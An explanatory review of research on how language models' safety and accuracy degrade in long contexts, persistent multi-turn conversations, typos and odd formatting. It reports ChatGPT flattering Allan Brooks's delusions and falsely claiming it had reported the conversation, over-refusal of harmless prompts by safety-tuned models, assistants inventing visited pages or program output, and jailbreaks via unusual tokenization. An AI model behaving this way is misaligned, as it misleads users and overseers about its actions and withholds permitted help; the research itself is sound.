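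Two smaller experiments separated content from length. In one, Lu and colleagues paired 400 instructions with random words, an unrelated document or the original document, all of the same length. All four models were least safe with the original document and about equally safe with the other two. The other experiment cut 200 documents of more than 8,000 words down to their most relevant paragraphs, up to a set length. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and barely changed after that, so the document's subject matter affected them much more than its length. The Llama 3.1 models kept getting less safe as more text was added, so length affected them as well.

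A relevant document may have this effect because it makes a harmful request look like ordinary office work. A model that wouldn't explain money laundering from scratch may still summarise an article about it in a way that helps a launderer. The results by type of task fit this explanation. With a document in the context, the models were safe in 46.3% of question-answering cases on average, but in less than 30% of cases when the task was to write, brainstorm, summarise or rewrite something.

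Safety training on short examples doesn't seem to fix this. An unrelated training set with the same name, *LongSafety* (2024), contains long examples of safe behaviour, and training on it made models safer in both long and short contexts. Training on short safety examples together with long examples of ordinary tasks wasn't enough to make them safe in long contexts.

### When the model has to infer the harm

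A long text may imply a harmful aim without stating it in any single sentence. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, presented 100 harmful requests to 15 models in two ways. One version stated the full request at a single point in the context. The other only implied it across several passages, which the model had to combine to work out the aim. Both versions ended with a neutral question. The surrounding text came from books and was up to 64,000 tokens long.

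When the text stated the aim outright, the models replied safely in 100% of cases with no surrounding text and in 95% of cases at 64,000 tokens. When the models had to infer the aim, they replied safely in 55% and 42% of cases. Most of the gap between the two conditions therefore existed before Fu and colleagues added any surrounding text. Longer text widened the gap, but nearly all of the decline in safe replies when the aim had to be inferred came by 16,000 tokens, when the rate was 43%.

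Results varied widely between models. When the aim had to be inferred, GPT-5.2 fell from 85% safe without surrounding text to 78% at 64,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 81% to 52%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 35% to 15%. An open Qwen3 model improved from 44% to 60%. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that also became far less safe when the aim was stated outright, falling from 100% to 55%.

Fu and colleagues used a lenient definition of "safe". A judging model scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning that the reply fully served the harmful aim, counted as unsafe. A model that couldn't piece the aim together would therefore also count as safe. To check for this, the researchers built harmless aims in the same way and asked GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to reconstruct them. It succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases at every length, so confusion probably doesn't explain its safe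 replies to harmful aims.

More reasoning before the reply made safe replies more common. At 64,000 tokens, the larger GPT-oss-120b gave safe replies to inferred aims in 12% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 63% at its highest. The reasoning text of GPT-oss-20b suggests why. At 16,000 tokens, the model combined the passages but failed to recognise the result as harmful in 72.7% of cases at the lowest setting and 13.0% at the highest. Reasoning text is imperfect evidence of what drives a model's reply, and Fu and colleagues don't treat it as proof.

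They also tested SafePATH and STAR-1, two versions of a small reasoning model that other researchers had given extra safety training. The share of safe replies to inferred aims rose from 34.2% in the original model to 82.3% in SafePATH and 55.0% in STAR-1. But both versions also refused far more prompts from a separate, harmless set. The original model refused 1.6% of these, SafePATH 41.2% and STAR-1 36.4%. A model that refuses this many harmless prompts may not have learned to recognise inferred harm at all.

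### A user who keeps asking

None of these experiments includes a user who tries again after a refusal. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) studied this in three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B). Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and the guard classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

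Across the six combinations of model and request, between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe. By the sixth reply, the range was 38% to 61%, and by the 51st, 15% to 44%. The sixth-reply figures cover every path through a tree of 2,048 possible conversations, repeated ten times for each combination. The 51st-reply figures come from 2,500 single conversations per combination.

Asking repeatedly would make an unsafe reply more likely even if the model's behaviour never changed. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, a user who asked six times would have a 47% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.9⁶), and a user who asked 51 times would almost certainly get one. But the share of safe replies at each turn would stay at 90%. In this study it fell steeply, so something about the conversation was making later replies less safe.

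By Llama Guard's labels, the user's messages generally became safer as the conversation went on, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse, so the labels don't support the explanation that the user was becoming more aggressive. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the history itself plays a part. Earlier requests and half-concessions stay in the context, and once the assistant has begun to go along with the request, its own replies make further compliance more likely. This would fit how models produce text, since after several pages of an assistant helping, more help is a more natural continuation than a sudden refusal.

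Salmani and Lewis don't claim that accumulated context is the sole cause. A message that looks innocent to a classifier can still serve the original aim. They also don't blame length alone, because the number of turns, the user's requests and the assistant's earlier replies all grow together in their design. Testing the same request after an equally long but harmless conversation would help separate these factors.

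The study also covers only two requests and three fairly small models, and it relies on one classifier, whose labels may shift as the conversation around a reply becomes more hostile. It shows convincingly that these models can reply well at first and badly later, but not how often this happens with other requests or with the largest commercial models.

### Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT

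The million-word conversation between Allan Brooks and ChatGPT shows how a model can drift over a long conversation outside an experiment. Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die. It also urged him to contact the US National Security Agency.

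Adler also ran some of OpenAI's safety classifiers on parts of the conversation. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness, according to the press report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. It's unclear whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on conversations at the time.

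When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It said it was doing so, and later that it had marked the conversation for human review as a serious incident. It repeated the claim when he asked whether it was true. ChatGPT has no function for reporting or marking conversations in this way, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which replied with advice on how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

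ChatGPT's failure here was that it kept agreeing with Brooks, whereas the experiments involved requests that a model should obviously refuse. By the later weeks, ChatGPT was working from only part of the conversation, perhaps with some stored memories. Its earlier praise and Brooks's growing conviction may also have led it to praise him more. A single case with no comparison can't show how much each of these contributed. But the transcripts do show that ChatGPT could keep agreeing with him for weeks without anything in the product stopping it.

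### What have developers changed since?

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long time it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The statement gives no failure rates and does not separate the effects of conversation length, earlier content and user persistence.

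OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, it scored the new version at 92% compliance with its intended behaviour and the previous one at 27%. In an addendum to the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI reported that the score on a test of emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. The Decoder reports that OpenAI put the new version's reliability in longer, harder conversations at over 95%. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so the 27% doesn't mean that the earlier model failed in most real conversations about mental health.

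OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes two changes aimed at risks that build up over time. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further to recognise warning signs across a conversation, and added safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes these notes, and ChatGPT receives them only when there is a serious safety concern. They address cases where someone mentions wanting to hurt another person in one chat and asks a harmless-looking question in the next.

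The company reports that, in tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% safe to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests that the added caution didn't affect everyday chats.

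Models' resistance to attacks spread over several turns has improved unevenly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 against attackers that adapt during a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports an improvement on such attacks, including against attackers quite different from those used in training. The test gives the attacker multiple attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them, which is a sensible way to measure resistance to persistent attackers. OpenAI also reports gains on conversations in which no single message reveals the harmful intent, along with fewer needless refusals, so the gains didn't come simply from refusing more often.

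Anthropic's results show a similar gap between single requests and conversations. On single requests about suicide and self-harm that involved clear risk, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and the older Opus 4.1 did so 97.2% of the time. In conversations of several turns, the figures were 86% and 56%. The two tests use different material, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. But the single-request scores are almost identical, so looking only at them would miss the 30-point difference between the models in conversation. Anthropic also gives its models real conversations that have already gone wrong and checks whether the models recover, which directly tests how strongly earlier content influences them.

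Anthropic mostly reports stability in longer conversations for its 2026 models. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 does about as well overall as the model before it, but tends to raise concerns earlier about where a conversation is heading. Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8, although Anthropic says some of its replies on reducing the harm of risky behaviour were longer and more detailed than they should be. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models.

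The newest models are probably much safer in long conversations than the ones in the published experiments. How far that improvement extends is less certain, because a multi-turn test can still be short. Salmani and Lewis put the usual range at three to ten turns, and in their own study safety kept declining well past ten. Agents can run for far longer. When OpenAI built an internal model to work on its own for very long periods, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what had gone wrong, strengthened the safeguards, and then restored staff access under monitoring.

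## How much do typos and odd formatting change answers?

Even in a short input, a typo or stray space can change several of the tokens a model receives, though it rarely confuses a human reader. In some models from 2023, changing only the punctuation and spacing of a prompt could move a test score by tens of points. Newer models are far less sensitive to formatting, but heavy typos still reduce their accuracy.

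### How a small slip changes the tokens

In Turkish, "gün sayısı" means "day count". If the writer types the space one letter too late, it becomes "güns ayısı". The TokSuite study by Altıntaş and colleagues shows how two tokenizers split the mistyped phrase. The tokenizer for mBERT, an older Google model, splits it into "gün", "s", "ay" and "ısı", while Llama 3.2's splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". The Llama pieces include neither of the original words, and two of them are other Turkish words, "ay" ("moon") and "ısı" ("heat").

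One wrong letter can lower a model's accuracy, because a misspelt word rarely has its own token and the tokenizer usually splits it into pieces. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared keyboard typos with added filler words in four tokenizers. The typos broke up the text two to three times as much as the filler words did, which the study links to their larger effect on accuracy.

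Tokenizers can also split correctly spelled words. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", which one tokenizer splits into "O", "str", "ich" and "es". Models in that study generally did better on texts in which every word stayed whole, and replacing a split word with an unsplit synonym sometimes helped. But tokenizers mostly split rare words, which may be harder for a model anyway, so the comparison doesn't show that splitting caused the difference.

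TokSuite offers better evidence because its 14 models are identical except for their tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues wrote 40 easy questions in five languages, such as "What is the capital of France?", and added some mathematics and science questions. Native speakers then altered the questions in ways that real users might. The study reports relative loss, the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy on clean text, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of 25%.

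The average loss was 24%, ranging from 17% to 27% depending on the tokenizer. TokenMonster did best, although it has only 32,000 tokens and its developer built it on English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that its consistency helps. It treats "hello" the same with or without a space in front, for example, while many tokenizers have a separate token for each. But the model that used TokenMonster was less accurate on clean text.

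ByT5 splits text into single bytes, so a wrong letter changes only a byte or two. It lost 4% on English spelling and grammar mistakes, compared with an average of 11%, but it needs far more tokens for the same text.

Decorative characters, such as letters in circles, caused the largest losses, averaging 53%. XGLM lost only 11% because its tokenizer first converts such characters to plain ones, which also means the model can't write them. Typos, scanning errors and similar noise caused losses of 15% in English and 21% in the other languages.

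Making the models larger hardly helped. With the same tokenizer, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%. These figures probably overstate the losses somewhat, because Altıntaş and colleagues chose questions that most of their models answered correctly on clean text. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky, and any rewording could have changed them.

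### The same text cut up differently

A typo changes both the text and its tokens. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) isolates the effect of the tokens by keeping the text the same and splitting it into different tokens from the model's own vocabulary. For example, the single token "probable" could become "prob" and "able". Models normally see only the standard split in training, so one might expect unfamiliar splits to confuse them badly.

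Jain and colleagues examined OLMo-2 7B, an open model, at many points during its training. They split the same prompt into tokens in the standard way and in alternative ways, then compared the model's vectors at the end of the prompt. The differences between the standard and alternative versions shrank as training went on, in every layer they examined except the last. The model therefore learned to treat different splits of a text as nearly the same, even though its developers hadn't trained it to do so.

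The remaining differences still affected the output. On the programming test HumanEval, the model solved some problems only when the prompt had an unusual split. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such splits got harmful requests past safety filters.

One study found that stronger models generally remained stronger when text was split into tokens in unusual ways. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that tolerance of such splits varies widely between languages, models and tasks, and doesn't depend only on how strong a model is. The findings are compatible because a strong model's score can drop more than a weak one's and still be higher.

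If models cope fairly well with unfamiliar tokens, those tokens are probably only part of the reason typos make answers worse. A typo also removes information about which word the writer meant.

### Equivalent formats, different scores

Formatting can change a model's answers even when the wording stays the same. A multiple-choice prompt might label its parts "Question:" and "Answer:" and its options A and B, or use "QUESTION-" and "ANSWER-" with options 1 and 2. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues compared equivalent formats of this kind on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, and reported a spread of up to 76 accuracy points between the best and worst formats.

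Rewording a prompt could matter nearly as much. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which the Llama 2 70B chat model scored 9.4% with its worst prompt, 45 points lower than with its best.

Both figures are extremes, and a user who picks one reasonable format will usually get a score between them. The spread also depends on how many formats a researcher tries, because each additional format can widen it but never narrow it. The spread was still a serious problem for anyone comparing models, because most evaluation sets used a single format, and that choice could decide which model looked better.

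### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with 15 perturbations, which are controlled changes meant to leave the correct answer the same. Six damage the text: typos, missing small words such as "the", extra spaces around punctuation, random runs of spaces, merged words and split words. Three pad both ends of the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks. Three add a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase, and three have GPT-4o reword the question.

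The researchers applied these changes to six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also had GPT-5 check whether the riskiest word changes had removed information from 2,400 questions, and it found a problem in only five. Human experts who checked a smaller sample mostly agreed with GPT-5.

The table shows each model's average accuracy on clean text across the six tests and how many points it lost under four of the perturbations. A negative number is a gain.

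| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Typos | Runs of spaces | Quotation marks | Free rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 21.6 | −3.2 |

Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt halved Llama 3.1 8B's score, to roughly chance level. The quotation marks barely affected the two commercial models, but typos lowered their scores by several points. Losses varied by test, and on MMLU alone, typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only about 2%. Except for GPT-5, the models lost little when the questions were reworded, perhaps because GPT-4o tidied up the questions as it reworded them.

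By default, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, a far higher rate than in most people's writing. The commercial models also had to answer with a single letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the test left out much of what these models do in normal use. But more reasoning may not help much. In a separate run with three of the most harmful word changes, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.8 points when it answered directly and 2.4 when it reasoned first.

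The exact drop in the open models' scores is uncertain because the paper gives two different sets of clean scores for them. Qwen3-32B averages 54.8% in one and 81.5% in the other. With either set, typos and padding hurt these models and rewording mostly doesn't.

Combining several kinds of damage to an input can lower accuracy much more than one kind alone. When Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with pairs of perturbations, some pairs lowered its accuracy by about 45%.

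On HumanEval, word-level damage cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the damage into their programs, for instance writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs couldn't run. The score is therefore a poor measure of whether the models understood the task. A space inside a name is an error in code, so the change no longer preserves the meaning.

### Hard questions or fragile answers?

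A model's mistakes may come from hard questions or from sensitivity to how they are written. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance of its results. Let Y be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, let D stand for the question and let P stand for the version of it, clean or perturbed. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

E_P[Y | D] is the share of versions of a question that the model gets right. The first term, which represents task difficulty, measures how much this share varies between questions. The second, which represents prompt sensitivity, measures how much the result varies between versions of the same question, averaged over all questions. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

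Suppose a model answers four versions of four questions:

| Question | Clean | Typos | Quotation marks | Reworded | Share correct | Variance between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The difficulty term is 0.125, the variance of the shares 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The sensitivity term is also 0.125, the average of the figures in the last column. The total is 0.25, so the brittleness score is 50%. Yet the model gets exactly two questions right in every version, so anyone comparing only its average accuracy would conclude that the changes had no effect.

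Most of the open models had brittleness scores of about 50%, and the two commercial models scored above 25%. A model can score about 50% even if far fewer than half of its answers are unreliable. For example, if a model always gets 98 of 100 questions right and gets the other two right in half of their versions, its total variance is so small that the two unstable questions account for half of it.

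This helps explain the high score on MMLU, where Romanou and colleagues think many models now know most of the material. They give the same explanation for GPQA, but guessing seems at least as likely a cause there, since a model that doesn't know an answer may guess differently for each version.

The researchers also ran each version only once, so any random variation in a model's answers counts as sensitivity. They therefore treat their figures as upper limits.

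A single perturbation also changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Many of these changes were probably swaps between models with similar scores, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which were less than two points apart on clean text. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the order most. Without worked examples in the prompt, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks, where 1 means an identical order. For most other perturbations it was above 0.8.

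### Voice commands and medical texts

A typo can damage a large part of a very short input. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) studied 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*. The models had to match a user's words to one of a fixed list of actions, such as matching "Set an alarm for 7am" to the action for setting an alarm. The robustness test used 500 commands from MASSIVE, a collection of voice-assistant requests that average about seven words.

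Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text, typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 25.9 points. Swapping neighbouring words lowered it by 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation made almost no difference. Accuracy on clean text didn't predict how much a model would lose. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points with typos, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the same developer, lost only 1.3. Ganesh and colleagues used a single random set of typos, and 1.3 points is only six or seven commands, so another set could well change the order of the best models, but the gap between the best and the worst is too large to be chance.

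Putting the text in lower case reportedly caused a loss of exactly 0.0 points for all 28 models, which would be surprising if the text had really changed. More likely, the commands were already in lower case. If so, the result doesn't show that capital letters are unimportant.

In medicine, where the stakes are higher, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT (specialised for biomedical text) in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*. The models judged the sentiment of short texts, sorted medical abstracts by disease, and answered questions about medical notes. The researchers added typos, replaced words with sound-alikes ("decease" for "disease"), or removed up to half of the words.

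In 56% of 270 comparisons, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. It fell by more than half in 15 comparisons, 12 of which involved the GPT model. Removing words did the most harm. In a summary with 24 comparisons for each kind of change, it never improved performance and caused all four collapses. Some of this harm is unavoidable, since even a careful human reader couldn't recover every missing word. A model that fails on such text may not be fragile, and the better response may be to ask for what is missing.

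Some of the improvements don't mean the model understood the text better. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had the official label "digestive system disease", but the model classed it as a tumour. When the researchers garbled "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the official label, so its score went up. Its first answer was arguably just as good, and the model switched because it could no longer recognise the most important word.

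### What makes models less sensitive?

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) compared several remedies on eight open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each in ten formats. The baseline was ordinary prompts with two worked examples.

Batch calibration did best overall. A model may favor one answer regardless of the question, and changing the format can shift that bias. The method averages the model's log-probability for each answer over a batch of questions, then subtracts that average before picking the likeliest answer. This raised the average accuracy of all eight models and significantly reduced the spread for six. But the method assumes the answers are fairly evenly distributed. When 90% of the examples had the same correct answer, its performance dropped more than that of any other method.

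Another method runs the same question in several formats and averages the probabilities. It significantly reduced the spread in four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could drag down the average. Fine-tuning the models on text in varied formats raised accuracy a lot, but it significantly reduced the spread in only one model and increased it in another.

Seleznyov and colleagues found that, in every model they tested, format affected accuracy more when the model wrote its answer than when they took the option to which it gave the highest probability. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with the other method. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because a written answer had to match the expected text exactly, so a model could pick the right option and still be marked wrong for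 phrasing it differently.

Most of these methods need the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Majority voting works without them by running each question in several formats and keeping the most common answer, so one bad format does little harm. It reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with almost no change in accuracy. The drawback is having to run every question several times.

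An easier option is to put a worked example in the prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that a single example substantially reduced sensitivity. Examples don't reliably help, though. In Brittlebench, quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points without examples and by 27.3 points with examples.

### How much sensitivity is left in frontier models?

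There is fairly strong evidence that format sensitivity is fading. On ten of their tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues measured average spreads of 16 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 3 to 5 for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity* also found that sensitivity falls as models within a series get larger, and that almost all models trained to follow instructions are less sensitive than their base models.

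Results from later models support the same conclusion. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tested whether rewording its prompts changed models' scores for keeping to constraints in long conversations. Across three rewordings of 50 scenarios, the scores of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved by at most 2.8 points, and their ranking stayed the same. The ranking was unlikely to change, however, because Gemini scored nearly 30 points below the other two.

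Averages can hide larger effects on individual tasks, where the spread for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 still reached 8 to 10 points. Typos seem to be a more persistent problem than formatting, judging by the losses of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in Brittlebench. A plausible reason is that a model can learn to ignore formatting that carries no information, but it has to work out what a misspelt word was meant to be.

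None of these studies covers the best models of late 2026, which are probably even more robust. A typo or two in a question to one of them is likely to have a negligible effect. Typos can affect small open models more, so a company that uses one to sort customer messages should test it on real messages with their typos left in. Even a three-point spread matters when comparing models, since developers often compare benchmark scores that differ by less than that.

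## What do models do when a request is damaged or missing?

Typos can affect whether a model refuses a request, as well as whether it answers correctly. A few misspellings may make a harmful request look less like the ones a model learned to refuse, or may confuse a model that would otherwise have complied. Models also reply to messages that contain no request.

### Ordinary mistakes in harmful requests

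Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, gave several open models harmful questions altered with typos or paraphrasing of the kind that ordinary users produce. The alterations turned some refusals into unsafe answers and some unsafe answers into refusals. As with accuracy, such changes can cancel out in an average, so evaluators need to compare responses to the original and altered versions of each question.

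Some changes in a model's responses would happen without any typos, because chat software usually picks tokens with some randomness. If a model refuses a question 90% of the time, two runs of the same question will give different results 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A fair test therefore also repeats the unchanged question.

Aithos' *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* compares a published scenario, which tests whether a model will break the law, with reworded variants. How often one model broke the law varied by 45 percentage points with small changes in wording, such as a different company name, far more than it varied between repeated runs. The models broke the law more often in the original scenario than on average across the variants, so testing only the original wording would have overstated the problem.

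Typos can also weaken probes, which are small detectors that check a model's internal vectors for signs of an attack. *Latent Undertow* describes a fix that recovers most of the lost performance.

### When the reply has to be in JSON

The required reply format can also affect whether a model refuses. In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested 12 models on 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. The models had to answer all but 2,580 of the prompts in JSON, with fields for a decision (refuse, comply or abstain) and a short justification. They could answer the rest freely. The table shows results for four of the models.

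| Model | Harmless tasks refused, JSON (%) | Harmless tasks refused, free reply (%) | "Jailbreak success", JSON (%) | "Jailbreak success", free reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.4 | 0 | 50.8 | 99.5 |
| Grok-4 | 3.6 | 0 | 68.9 | 93.4 |
| Command-R | 20.3 | 0 | 78.8 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.7 | 0 | 97.8 | 100 |

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that the JSON format inflates refusals without stopping jailbreaks. The first claim is well supported, since GPT-4o refused about two thirds of the harmless tasks in JSON and none when it could reply freely. Listing "refuse" as one of three options probably makes the model more likely to choose it.

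The second half is weaker, because the "jailbreak" tasks were harmless too. They were Wikipedia text surrounded by manipulative wording, and a "success" means only that the model went along with the task. Llama 3.3 70B refused nine in ten harmless tasks without this wording and almost none with it, so its refusals in this format had little to do with harm.

The study includes only 60 plainly harmful requests, five per language. With free replies, the models failed to refuse between 12% and 21% of them. In JSON, unsafe words or a planted marker appeared in at most 2.1% of the replies from ten of the models, and in 12% and 39% of those from the other two. But a one-line justification leaves little room for dangerous instructions, so these results aren't good evidence that the format makes models safer either.

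Pattnayak and Chowdhuri count one of their examples as a successful jailbreak even though it contains no request. The "task" is two sentences in Odia about how doors close off a house and keep it secure. The model chose "comply" and incorrectly explained that the text gives geographical and population details.

### Messages without a request

Most software returns an error when it can't process its input. A language model has no built-in check for this, so it has to learn to respond sensibly to a blank or garbled message. It fails safely if its reply is coherent, identifies the problem with the input, and doesn't answer a question the user didn't ask.

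LatticeFlow AI's test of malformed inputs is one attempt to specify this. The vendor's description gives no results for any named model, so it is useful as a checklist but not as evidence of how often models fail. The test has six categories. The last column below applies its general rule that a model should recover the user's intent if there is one and otherwise ask.

| Category | Example | A good reply |
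|---|---|---|
| Empty | A blank message or a single character | Asks what the user needs |
| Oversized or truncated | A huge paste, or a message that stops mid-sentence | Answers if the request is clear, otherwise asks |
| Non-text noise | A question full of emoji and invisible characters | Answers the question |
| Unexpected language | A sentence that switches between two languages | Answers the question |
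| Structured noise | A request buried in pasted JSON or HTML | Finds the request and answers it |
| Gibberish | Keyboard mashing or random words | Asks the user to rephrase |

In an example of a bad reply, an airline's assistant receives a string of random letters, offers to help with "that cancellation", and asks for a booking reference and email address.

LatticeFlow AI measures the request failure rate, which is the share of messages that produce an error instead of a reply, and the graceful handling rate, which is the share of replies that an LLM judge considers appropriate. Both are necessary because the graceful handling rate excludes messages that produce errors. If 10 of 100 messages cause errors and the judge approves 81 of the 90 replies, the graceful handling rate is 90%, but only 81 of the 100 messages got a reply the judge approved.

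The specification has two weaknesses. It counts every error as a failure, although an error that says "message is empty" may be what a developer wants. It also ignores whether the reply is true. A model that receives half a contract and invents the other half could pass, as long as it engages with what the user wanted. For a cut-off file, failing safely should include telling the user that the text stops early, because they may not have noticed.

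Sometimes the request is clear but the material it refers to is missing, as when the model can't open a link. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) documents conversations in which assistants claimed to have visited a linked page or presented invented output as the result of running a program. Some users objected, but others did not. These fabrications are harder to spot than a strange reply to gibberish because the answer looks like what the user asked for.

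Researchers often remove malformed messages before they can study them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), for example, used a model to sort real user queries and instructed it to label gibberish and correct the spelling of the rest.

### How often does nonsense cause runaway replies?

A model may also respond to nonsense by writing far too much. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely this is for ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study's prompts came from a program that drew random points and picked the nearest tokens in a separate model's vocabulary.

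Extreme replies are rare, so finding them by chance would take a great many prompts. The researchers instead worked in stages. They ran a first batch, kept the prompts with the longest replies, and made small changes to those to produce the next batch. If each stage keeps a fraction p₀ of the prompts, and a fraction f of the final batch passes the chosen length, then after k stages the estimated probability is

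p = p₀ᵏ × f

For example, if two stages each keep a tenth of the prompts and a quarter of the final batch passes the limit, the estimate is 0.1² × 0.25, or 0.25%. The method needed as few as 200 replies from a model.

Eshra and colleagues provoked extreme behaviour in all 12 models, though they tested the commercial ones only for length, not repetition. The probabilities varied a lot between models, and also with the vocabulary that supplied the tokens. Hardly anyone sends random tokens on purpose, and Eshra and colleagues say their figures don't estimate how often this happens in real use. The main harm to a company that pays by the token would be a higher bill.

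### Under-trained tokens

A single token can cause odd behaviour even in a clear request. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, grouped the tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by meaning and found that the same few strange strings kept turning up. When asked to repeat these strings, ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a space in front) as "distribute", and an older GPT-3 model responded to "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk" and to other strings with excuses such as "I can't hear you".

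They then tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and found 374 that caused problems. About 241 of these were mostly fragments of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". The other 133 or so were stranger. OpenAI seems to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT within weeks, but GPT-4 still misread some tokens that June. According to Willison (2023), it read " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". The token probably comes from the username of davidjl123, a Reddit user who had posted 163,477 times in a forum where people count upwards together.

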